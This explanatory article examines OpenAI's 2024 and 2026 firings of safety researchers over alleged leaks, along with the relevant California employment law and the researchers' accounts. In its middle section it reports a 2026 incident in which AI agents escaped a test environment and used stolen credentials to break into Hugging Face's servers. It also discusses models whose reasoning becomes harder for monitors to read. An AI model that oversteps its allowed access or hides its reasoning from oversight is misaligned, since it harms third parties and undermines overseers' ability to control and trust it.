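# Leak and confidentiality allegations as grounds for firing AI lab staff

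## Employment at will and the secrecy duties of AI lab staff

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ researchers to study how those systems might cause harm, and require them to keep much of what they see at work secret. These duties can conflict. In a typical dispute, a company fires a safety researcher and says it did so because she leaked confidential information. She responds that the leak is an excuse and that the company fired her for complaining about safety. OpenAI fired staff in disputes of this kind in 2024 and 2026.

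Confidential information is whatever an employer's contract or policy bars staff from sharing. Only some of it is a trade secret, which is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A leak is the disclosure of confidential information to someone not authorised to have it. A researcher fired over an alleged leak may claim that the allegation was a pretext (a stated reason that is not the real one) and that the dismissal was retaliation. In law, retaliation means punishment for a protected disclosure rather than for any dissent, as in ordinary speech. A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from reprisal because of its subject, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. A researcher punished for other dissent may therefore have no legal case, even if she is right about her employer's motive.

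People who argue about such a dismissal are often arguing about different questions. A court decides whether the company broke the law, under rules about who must prove what. Whether the company or the researcher behaved well is a moral question, since she promised secrecy but may also have known something the public had good reason to want to hear. Outsiders must also judge how far to believe either side, probably without seeing the leaked document or the internal investigation, and often without a verdict.

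### At-will employment in California

The law starts from a rule that favours the employer. Under at-will employment, either side may end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, the rule is section 2922 of the Labor Code. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, current to January 2025, either party may end a job that has no specified term by giving notice to the other, and a specified term is one longer than a month.

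The California Supreme Court showed how far the rule goes in *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000). John Guz had worked for Bechtel, an engineering company, for about 22 years when it dissolved his six-person unit and laid him off. Managers cited a downturn in workload. Guz produced evidence that the unit's workload was high, and argued that the company really wanted to remove people it considered poor performers without giving them the warnings its own policy required. The court did not need to decide whether he was right, because nothing in Bechtel's policies limited its freedom to close a unit. The company could do so for any reason or none, even if unhappiness with the unit's work had influenced the decision.

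Proof that an employer gave a false reason for a dismissal helps the employee when the false reason hides one that the law forbids, but it does not make the dismissal unlawful on its own.

Guz also argued that the law reads a duty of good faith into every contract and that an arbitrary dismissal breaches it. Several lower courts had said something similar. The California Supreme Court disapproved those decisions, holding that good faith governs how the parties carry out the terms they agreed to and cannot add a promise of continued work that nobody made. When a job is at will, the employer's motive and lack of care are usually irrelevant. A lab that runs a sloppy leak investigation and fires the wrong person has done nothing unlawful under this rule.

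An employer and employee can depart from at-will employment by agreeing, in express words or by conduct, that the company will dismiss only for good cause, which rules out trivial, capricious and pretextual reasons. Long service, pay rises and warm reviews do not prove such an agreement by themselves. Written personnel policies are better evidence. Bechtel had told its staff that it could terminate them at its option, yet the court thought a jury could still find that the company had bound itself to the detailed procedures in its other documents. By the same reasoning, an AI company's written promise of a disciplinary procedure, or of no reprisals for raising concerns internally, could become a term of the employment contract. That would depend largely on the wording and on whether staff could reasonably rely on it. An employee would have the ordinary remedy for breach of contract, without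 the punitive damages that a jury can award for some other wrongs.

In *May I fire someone based on at-will status?*, the California Chamber of Commerce warns its members that relying on at-will status alone does not protect them against most types of wrongful termination suit. Employers therefore have cause to record a reason for firing someone, even though the at-will rule does not require them to give one.

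### Dismissal against public policy

Some of the limits on the at-will rule are statutes. California forbids dismissal on grounds such as age, and section 1102.5 of its Labor Code protects certain whistleblowers. The courts have added a limit of their own, the tort of wrongful discharge in violation of public policy. (A tort is a civil wrong that does not depend on any contract.)

The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1980). Gordon Tameny, who had worked for the oil company for 15 years, alleged that it fired him for refusing to pressure independent petrol stations into an illegal price-fixing scheme. The company's personnel records listed the reasons as "incompetence" and "unsatisfactory performance". It conceded that firing someone for refusing to commit a crime would be unlawful, but argued that Tameny could sue only for breach of contract.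 The court held that the duty not to punish an employee for obeying the criminal law comes from the law itself, not from the contract, so he could sue in tort and seek punitive damages. The judges had to assume at that stage that his allegations were true, so the decision does not settle why he was fired.

One judge dissented because the legislature had already declared the policy in section 2922 and had made its own exceptions. His worry about judges inventing policy shaped later law. By the time of *Stevenson v. Superior Court (Huntington Memorial Hospital)* (1997), the California Supreme Court required a policy supporting the tort to rest on a constitutional or statutory provision, benefit the public and not merely the individual, have existed at the time of the dismissal, and be fundamental and substantial. Besides deferring to the legislature, the court tied the tort to enacted law mainly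 to give employers fair notice, since they can be expected to know the statutes but not to guess what a judge will later think important.

In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998), the California Supreme Court applied the test to an employee whose job was safety. Richard Green inspected aircraft parts for a manufacturer that supplied Boeing. He said that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. He complained to supervisors and the company president, never to anyone outside, and began photocopying inspection reports as proof. The company then closed the night shift, citing a fall in orders, and let him go while keeping some less experienced inspectors. It argued that it could fire Green even if his complaints were the reason, because no statute or constitutional provision specifically prohibited what he had complained about. The court let his claim go ahead because federal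 safety regulations covered the subject, and they were close enough to enacted law since an agency had issued them to carry out an aviation statute.

Without those regulations, Green would probably have lost. In the same opinion, the California Supreme Court described two earlier cases in which employees did lose. One had told management about his supervisor's history of embezzlement, which the court regarded as the employer's private concern. The other had complained of breaches of the company's internal operating practices, and the court said the tort does not exist to enforce an employer's own policies. Under that second ruling, an AI safety researcher fired for accurately reporting that her company released a model in breach of its published safety commitments would have little basis for a tort claim, unless a law such as SB 53, California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, made those commitments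 a legal duty.

Whether a firing is unfair and whether it is unlawful are separate questions. A company that misreads an access log and fires an innocent person has wronged her but may well have broken no law. The same can be true of a company that fires a researcher over a memo arguing that it is moving too fast, and calls it a leak case, if the memo reported nothing that the law protects. A company may also be liable for firing a researcher who broke a reasonable secrecy rule, even if her colleagues think she deserved to go, because its actual reason was her report of a crime to a regulator.

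### What lab staff sign

Technology workers commonly sign a confidentiality and inventions agreement when they join a company. LACI's *Sample Proprietary Information and Inventions Agreement*, a template from a Los Angeles start-up incubator, gives an idea of how broad these agreements usually are. Its definition of "innovations" covers ideas and know-how whether or not any law would protect them. An employee who is unsure whether something is proprietary, or which colleagues may hear it, agrees to ask her manager. This is sensible enough for an engineer with a question about a product plan, but a researcher worried about her manager's own decision would have to ask that same manager.

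Security policies add rules of conduct on top of the contract, such as which accounts and messaging systems staff may use for work. Using an unapproved means of communication is a channel breach, whatever was said through it. This differs from a leak because an employee can break the rule without telling an outsider anything secret.

Staff at AI start-ups take much of their pay as equity, in shares or similar units that "vest", or become theirs, over time. Unvested units normally go back to the company when someone leaves. Vested units resemble wages already earned, and an employee who sees them that way may not expect a later contract to put them at risk.

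Some companies also use arbitration agreements, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. OpenAI's *Applicant Arbitration Agreement* applies to job applicants. It exempts some claims, including those that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, excludes from such agreements. Where employees have accepted similar terms, a dispute over a dismissal may be decided in a private hearing, and the documents that would show who was right may never become public.

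### The 2024 exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Staff receive the last contract when they leave. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported on the papers that OpenAI gave departing staff. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's central finding that the agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed was a breach. A promise not to criticise the company is called a non-disparagement clause, and it reaches further than a confidentiality clause in one respect, since it covers criticism based entirely on public information.

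Departing OpenAI staff stood to lose their vested equity if they did not sign an exit agreement that included a promise not to criticise the company. According to Gizmodo's summary of Vox's second report, some had only a week to decide. Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He avoided the new promise, but he was still bound by the confidentiality duties he had accepted when he joined.

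OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then obtained documents containing such provisions, and Gizmodo reported that the documents carried the signatures of Altman and two other executives. The signatures do not prove that Altman read the provisions, but they make his claim that he did not know about them less convincing.

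OpenAI reversed itself on 23 May and told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the promise was mutual. A spokesperson told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles, that the old language "doesn't reflect our values". According to these statements, no one lost vested equity. But a threat can silence people even if it is never carried out, and nobody can count the criticisms former staff withheld. The announced changes also did not alter confidentiality duties.

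That summer, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from raising concerns with the authorities, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the company to ask whether it had removed the restrictive terms and to request copies of the new versions (Grassley, 2024).

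By then, insiders had proposed their own rules in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter published on 4 June 2024. It was signed by 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, six of them anonymously. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be at fault. They also said that ordinary whistleblower law helped little because it deals with illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. The public-policy tort leaves the same gap.

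The signatories asked companies to accept four principles. Companies would not make agreements that bar risk-related criticism. They would give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would support a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected. They would also not retaliate against staff who make risk-related confidential information public after other processes have failed. The signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first.

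In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguishes information that would help a competitor copy a system from other nonpublic information. If managers say openly at work that they do not care whether their system makes fair decisions, an employee who repeats this outside reveals nothing about how the technology works, but under a broad confidentiality agreement she has still disclosed confidential information.

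An employer would find the fourth principle hardest to accept, because it seems to let the employee judge when the internal process has failed. Saunders offers a partial answer with an example in which company policy gives managers 30 days to say how they will deal with a concern. The employee hears nothing in that time, and only then speaks to a reporter, revealing as little as she can. Both sides can check whether a deadline like that was met. The deadline does not help with the harder case, in which the company replies on time and the employee thinks the reply is worthless.

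## The OpenAI dismissals of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI fired two researchers in April 2024 and three more around 1 October 2026, each time for allegedly mishandling confidential information. No public evidence shows that any of the five gave secrets to a reporter. Four of them have given their own accounts, and all four say they raised their concerns inside the company. No court has examined either set of dismissals, so the facts come from press reports, the researchers' accounts and a few short company statements.

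### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov

The technology news site The Information was the first to report that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for alleged leaks. It cited one person with knowledge of the matter and could not establish what either man had disclosed. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the firings followed an internal investigation. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems much more capable than themselves.

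Almost everything else known about Aschenbrenner's case comes from Aschenbrenner himself, who gave an interview to the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, the same week as the "Right to Warn" letter. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said he had written an internal memo about the company's security, which he thought was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing key algorithms or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He shared the memo with a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had what he described as a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

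He said the board then pressed management about security, and that management let him know it was very unhappy with him. The human resources department gave him a formal warning. According to Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*, he also said the company called it "racist" and "unconstructive" to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

A board oversees a company's managers, so an employee who sends it a memo has not shared the memo with an outsider. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI's managers objected to him bypassing them. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the warning or said which rule he broke.

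OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner several months later, over a different document. He said the company went through his digital files and accused him of leaking brainstorming notes on the safety and security measures that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would require. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. He had sent the notes to three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Aschenbrenner agrees that he shared them, but says he first checked them for anything sensitive and that OpenAI staff often asked outsiders for comments this way.

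He said OpenAI told him that the notes were sensitive because of a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He answered that the company had already published its aim of solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, within four years. An outsider could easily have guessed a planning date for AGI from that research deadline, though the two are not quite the same. If that line was the most sensitive thing in the notes, the leak was trivial, but outsiders cannot check whether it was because the notes are not public.

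Transformer reported Aschenbrenner's account of being questioned by a lawyer before the dismissal. He said the lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, on how much security AGI would need and on whether the government should be involved. He said the lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had done in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and soon took him back. Aschenbrenner was one of very few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return. An investigator looking into a line about AGI dates might reasonably ask what he thought about AI progress. The questions about loyalty and November 2023 have no obvious connection with the notes, though only his recollection supports any of this account.

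By his account, OpenAI fired him over the leak, an alleged lack of candour during the investigation, and the earlier warning. His most serious claim is that OpenAI told him outright that the security memo was why it was firing him rather than just warning him. Management may have been punishing a second offence more heavily than a first, as employers often do, but the first offence would then have been reporting a security problem to the board.

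An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company shared his commitment to building AGI safely but disagreed with many of his claims about its work, Hindustan Times reported. In July 2024, a spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. That contradicts what he says the company told him when it fired him, and neither side has published a record of the conversation. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, thought the story looked bad for OpenAI if true and complete, but noted that readers had heard only one side.

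Much less is known about Izmailov. He worked on reasoning and had earlier spent time on the safety team. Journalists have not reported what he allegedly disclosed, who received it or whether he had complained about anything, and he has not given an account like Aschenbrenner's. Both men's names appeared in the same news story, but that does not show that their cases were connected. Outsiders can therefore learn almost nothing from his dismissal about how OpenAI treats dissent.

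### What Korbak, Balesni and Wang were working on

In 2026, OpenAI fired the researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account of their case is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times.

Their main technical concern was whether people can read how an AI model reasons. In late 2024 OpenAI released a model that wrote out its reasoning steps, known as a chain of thought, on an internal scratchpad before it answered. Other developers adopted the method. A person or a monitoring program can read the chain of thought and may catch a model planning something it should not do. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper that urged developers to preserve this ability. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI therefore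 knew their views when it hired them.

In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing models that would reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose roughly two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI gave him permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it gave that permission.

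Korbak was in contact with Greenblatt through a different project. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for information they needed for a task.

OpenAI allowed METR, an outside evaluator, to conduct a limited inquiry. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help it read the logs. OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak said he had warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. METR published its report in late August. The report called the investigation "brief", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question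 the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story.

Greenblatt was thus an outsider with permission to see some of OpenAI's internal records. Whether a message to him was a leak would depend on its contents and on what OpenAI had cleared him to know.

Wang was best known for a campaign to slow AI development. The three researchers credit her with coining the term "pacing", which means slowing work on the most advanced systems so that safety research can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for pacing. The researchers count nearly 400 OpenAI employees among the signatories (The Straits Times, *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*). Altman had also endorsed the idea by the time OpenAI fired Wang.

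All three had also publicly criticised the company or its industry while they worked there. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, collects posts including one in which Balesni identified himself as an OpenAI employee and put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. His post supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates critics, at least up to the date he wrote it.

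### The leak investigation

On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, the change lets the model think longer before it writes each piece of its chain of thought, so people have less to read. In a post on X, Pachocki called the reporting "confused" and worried that the industry might start racing to build models that nobody can monitor.

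OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to look for the source, because a model's internal design, or "architecture", is among the most valuable secrets an AI company has. In October 2026, Anthropic promised METR's staff access much like an employee's, but it told its own employees not to share model architectures with them because it thought the risk of leaks was too high.

Within weeks of the article, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang "among others", according to Hindustan Times, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. It is unclear whether they could have refused. OpenAI has not said who the others were or what happened to them.

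Balesni said that the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages after a set time. The investigators apparently suspected that someone at OpenAI had told Greenblatt about the new design and that he had passed it on to The Information.

The security officers saw that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Korbak confirms that he used both Signal and OpenAI's own Slack with Greenblatt. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal. The two sides therefore largely agree on the facts of a channel breach, although Korbak says disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. They disagree about what the messages contained, and any that had already disappeared cannot show whether there was a leak.

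Greenblatt denies that he was the source of any confidential information in The Information's reporting, and told the Journal that he never shares such information with reporters. The three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. Redwood and METR, which has since hired Greenblatt, said they take confidentiality seriously.

About a week after the phone inspections, OpenAI fired the three researchers in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m. The Free Press Journal dates this to 1 October, the day the Journal broke the news. OpenAI's statement of 9 October says only "last week", so the meetings may have been slightly earlier. According to The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

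### The reasons given to Korbak and Balesni

Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reasons only in conversation. He told the Journal that the company accused him of a breach of trust for dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. He wrote on X that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but had not told him what he was supposed to have said or when. He added that talking to METR was his job. METR declined to comment on the firings to KJZZ.

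Balesni wrote that, in his exit call, OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders also cited their use of disappearing messages.

If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI accused Korbak of using the wrong channel and Balesni of talking to outsiders too much. Neither man says the company identified a particular secret he had given away. All three researchers say they never received a written explanation of what sensitive information they had mishandled. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with specific concerns, and predicted that it would not because, in his view, the firing was "pretextual".

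### Wang and the executive's email

Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, a reason unrelated to Greenblatt, Signal or METR.

She agrees that she had access to the inbox. She wrote that OpenAI had given it to her for recruiting work, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, nearly a year before the firings. The department did not remove it, and she could not do so herself. The mail app on her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own, so she could not tell them apart. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes, asked IT again to remove her access, and shared the contents with no one.

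OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. This is hard to reconcile with the only reason Wang says she received. The two accounts would be consistent if OpenAI objected to how often she opened the executive's messages, or to something she did afterwards, but it has not said so publicly. The word "repeatedly" matters because Wang describes a single mistake. The mail server's logs and her requests to the IT department would probably settle much of the disagreement, and OpenAI presumably holds both.

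It is also unclear whether Wang had any part in the suspected leak. The security officers inspected her phone, but the Journal reported only that "some" of the three had turned on disappearing messages, without saying which. OpenAI fired her at the same hour as the other two and has accused all three in the same words ever since.

### OpenAI's position and the researchers' denials

In its first statement, on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". "Accessing" may refer to Wang's case and "handling" to the other two, though the company has not explained the wording. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the allegation was about sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

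OpenAI gave its fullest account on 9 October, in a note from its research leaders that Financial Express published in full. They described a thorough investigation, violations of "clear policies", and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had released the day before. They said the decisions were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out. They also said that OpenAI has never fired anyone for raising concerns and will keep forgiving mistakes made in good faith. They wrote that staff argue about safety every day, often very critically, and praised the three for their contributions and willingness to challenge ideas.

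OpenAI has since told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that the use of Signal was not the sole reason for the firings. It has also spoken of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

A company can consistently welcome criticism and still fire a critic who mishandles secrets. It can also have good reasons not to explain the firing in detail, since the details might reveal the secret or intrude on the privacy of the people it fired. OpenAI says that it generally keeps employment matters private and that a public exchange would not resolve anything. But outsiders cannot examine the part of its case that OpenAI calls most serious, the breach of trust that the researchers' letter leaves out. As thezvi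 pointed out, OpenAI has not said whether it told the three what that breach was.

The claim that OpenAI has never fired anyone for raising concerns also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's account of 2024. His central allegation is that the company told him he was fired, rather than only warned, because of his security memo, so either the claim or his allegation must be false.

The three researchers deny being the source for The Information's article on the new architecture. In their letter, they wrote that their contacts with outsiders took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They said that Balesni had checked with his managers throughout and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also wrote that Korbak believed he was following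 OpenAI's policies and norms when he communicated with the outside evaluators to build trust.

The researchers also wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies for the Hugging Face inquiry, and that Balesni had acted within the company's norms "as they stood at the time". This is a weaker defence than saying that no written rule forbade what they did. OpenAI calls the policies clear. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether OpenAI had plainly told its staff how they could talk to METR and Redwood. The text of the policies would help answer that, but none of OpenAI's public statements quotes the rule it says the three broke.

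The researchers are not certain why OpenAI fired them. In October, Korbak said he believed the reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Later that month, after the Journal described the phone inspections, Balesni wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". On that explanation, the security team found deleted messages to a man it already suspected and drew the wrong conclusion, and nobody at OpenAI set out to silence a critic.

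### The open letter, Congress and the courts

The researchers published their letter on 8 October 2026, addressing it to OpenAI's board members and three of its safety and advisory bodies. They asked OpenAI to keep its public promise to give outside safety auditors a permanent place inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to keep letting its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. They also warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak later said he was hearing this from people still at the company. A research leader at OpenAI had already told staff in a 7 October memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations.

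The three fired researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but it did not. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Altman had promised employee-level access in September, but the evaluators' access is much narrower. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's Slack, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. All three researchers said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. Balesni added that outside auditors were already haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access during the week he left.

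Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, took up the case as soon as the news broke. "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," he said, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. At that point OpenAI had not named the researchers, and they had not given their account. Casar was already dissatisfied with OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. He had written to the company on 10 August, and in a follow-up letter he complained that OpenAI had not said in its response whether it would commit to guardrails against a recurrence.

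On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman a letter about the firings. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a firing offence. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

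The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and wrote that OpenAI had fired them for sharing information with an outside safety group. Neither side fully accepts that account. OpenAI says the misconduct went beyond dealings with an outside group, and the researchers say they shared nothing confidential. Calling the researchers whistleblowers does not settle whether the law protected anything they did disclose.

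No reply from OpenAI to the October letter was public by early December 2026. Companies are not legally required to answer letters from members of Congress, so a missed deadline has no legal consequence in itself.

By then, there had also been no public report of a lawsuit or a complaint to a government agency by Korbak, Balesni or Wang. They may still be preparing one, or pursuing a claim in private arbitration if their contracts require it. They may also have decided not to sue, which would not mean they accept OpenAI's version of events.

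California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over its AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, created a public nuisance by doing so, and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiries. Bonta blamed the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that puts growth and speed above safety. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. The firings do not come up in The Vanguard USA's account, in Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), or in the allegations described in Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The 31-page complaint could still mention them in passing, but the claims described in the press do not depend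 on why OpenAI dismissed anyone.

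## What counts as a leak, and why labs punish it

Employers use the word "leak", and vaguer phrases such as "mishandling sensitive information", for very different acts. An engineer who copies source code for a rival and a researcher who asks an outside colleague to comment on a draft may both have broken the same confidentiality agreement. The useful distinctions are what the employee shared, with whom, whether the company had authorised it, and what harm followed.

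| Act | Who receives the information | Is it a leak? | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving secrets to a competitor | A rival company | Yes | The rival skips years of costly research |
| Betting on inside knowledge | Nobody directly, though a bet can move a public price | Usually not, but it is misuse | Unfair profit, and a hint to anyone watching the market |
| Telling a reporter | Potentially everyone | Yes, if the information is confidential | Anything from embarrassment to the loss of a trade secret |
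| Consulting an outside safety researcher | One person or a small group | Only if the material is confidential and the company has not cleared that person to see it | Often none, unless the recipient passes it on |
| Telling the board | The people who oversee management | No | None to secrecy |
| Opening files without need | The employee alone | No, unless she passes them on | Loss of privacy, and one more person who could leak |
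| Using an unapproved channel | Whoever the employee is writing to | Not by itself | The company may lose its record of what she wrote |

### Cases without a safety dispute

AI companies also punish staff who misuse secrets but, as far as anyone has reported, never complained about safety. In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), the company alleges that Li sold about $7 million of his xAI shares in July, copied trade secrets onto his own devices on the day of his last sale, and resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI says that it discovered the copying two weeks after he resigned, during a routine review of security logs, and that Li then confessed, partly in a handwritten note. xAI did not name OpenAI as a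 defendant or allege that Li ever worked there.

Copying files to a personal device is not yet a leak, because nobody else has seen them. But an employer can act before the files reach a rival, and few people would expect it to wait.

Early in 2026 OpenAI told staff that it had fired an employee over bets on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes WIRED's report, in which a spokesperson said that company policy forbids using confidential information for personal gain. OpenAI did not name the employee, describe the trades, or publicly accuse the employee of telling anyone a secret. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that prediction markets have courted insiders, arguing that their bets are a useful "signal" to everyone else. If so, an insider who bets heavily on a launch date partly discloses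 it, even without telling anyone.

Meta fired about 20 people in February 2025 for sharing confidential information outside the company. A spokesperson told Quartz that Meta reminds its staff that leaking is against the rules "no matter the intent". The recipients included the press, according to *Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information* (Shibu, 2025), and recordings of internal meetings had recently reached reporters. Meta did not say what each person had disclosed. Some may have wanted to expose something they thought was wrong, while others may have been gossiping. Meta's rule covers both, although the law might treat them differently.

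These cases show that technology companies fire people over secrets even when those people have not criticized the company, so a dismissal for leaking is not suspicious in itself. But the cases only loosely resemble the disputed OpenAI firings. Li allegedly took files on his way to a competitor, and the OpenAI employee allegedly used secrets for personal gain. Nobody has publicly accused the fired safety researchers of either.

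Most of what OpenAI's critics did, or allegedly did, belongs in the lower half of the table. Aschenbrenner's notes to outside researchers were a leak if they were confidential and he had no permission to share them, but his memo to the board was not a leak. Wang did not disclose a secret to an outsider by opening an executive's email, nor did Korbak by using Signal, unless, for example, Wang forwarded the email or Korbak put confidential details in his messages.

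### Trade secrets and other confidential information

What the employee shared matters as much as who received it. An unpublished model architecture that a company guards closely would easily qualify as a trade secret, but much other confidential information would be of little use to a competitor.

METR handles secrets from several AI developers and sorts them into six levels of sensitivity. When it tests an unreleased model, it shares even the developer's name only with the researchers directly involved (METR, 2026). They refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". A rival who learned the developer's name might guess that a new model was coming, but could not build one from it. METR still has good reason to keep the name secret, because it has promised to.

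A company that says an employee mishandled "sensitive information" has not specified what kind. The kind of information affects how much harm the employee could have done, and so how severe a penalty seems fair. For example, the planning date for AGI in Aschenbrenner's notes was probably confidential, but a competitor could have gained little from it.

### The case for strict enforcement

AI companies have secrets that are valuable to competitors. Someone who copies a model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. A competitor that learns only the architecture still has to train its own model, but it can skip the failed experiments that led to the design. xAI said in its complaint that the secrets Li allegedly took could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work. A company suing for theft has an incentive to value its loss highly, but even a small fraction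 of that figure would justify a great deal of caution.

Weights and architectures need different protection. The weights of a large model fill enormous files, so a company can limit who can copy them and watch for large transfers. But an engineer can explain the main idea of an architecture in a few sentences over lunch or in a chat message, and no technical control will reliably stop that. The company has to rely on staff to follow rules about what they say and to whom, and it can do little to enforce those rules except punish people who break them.

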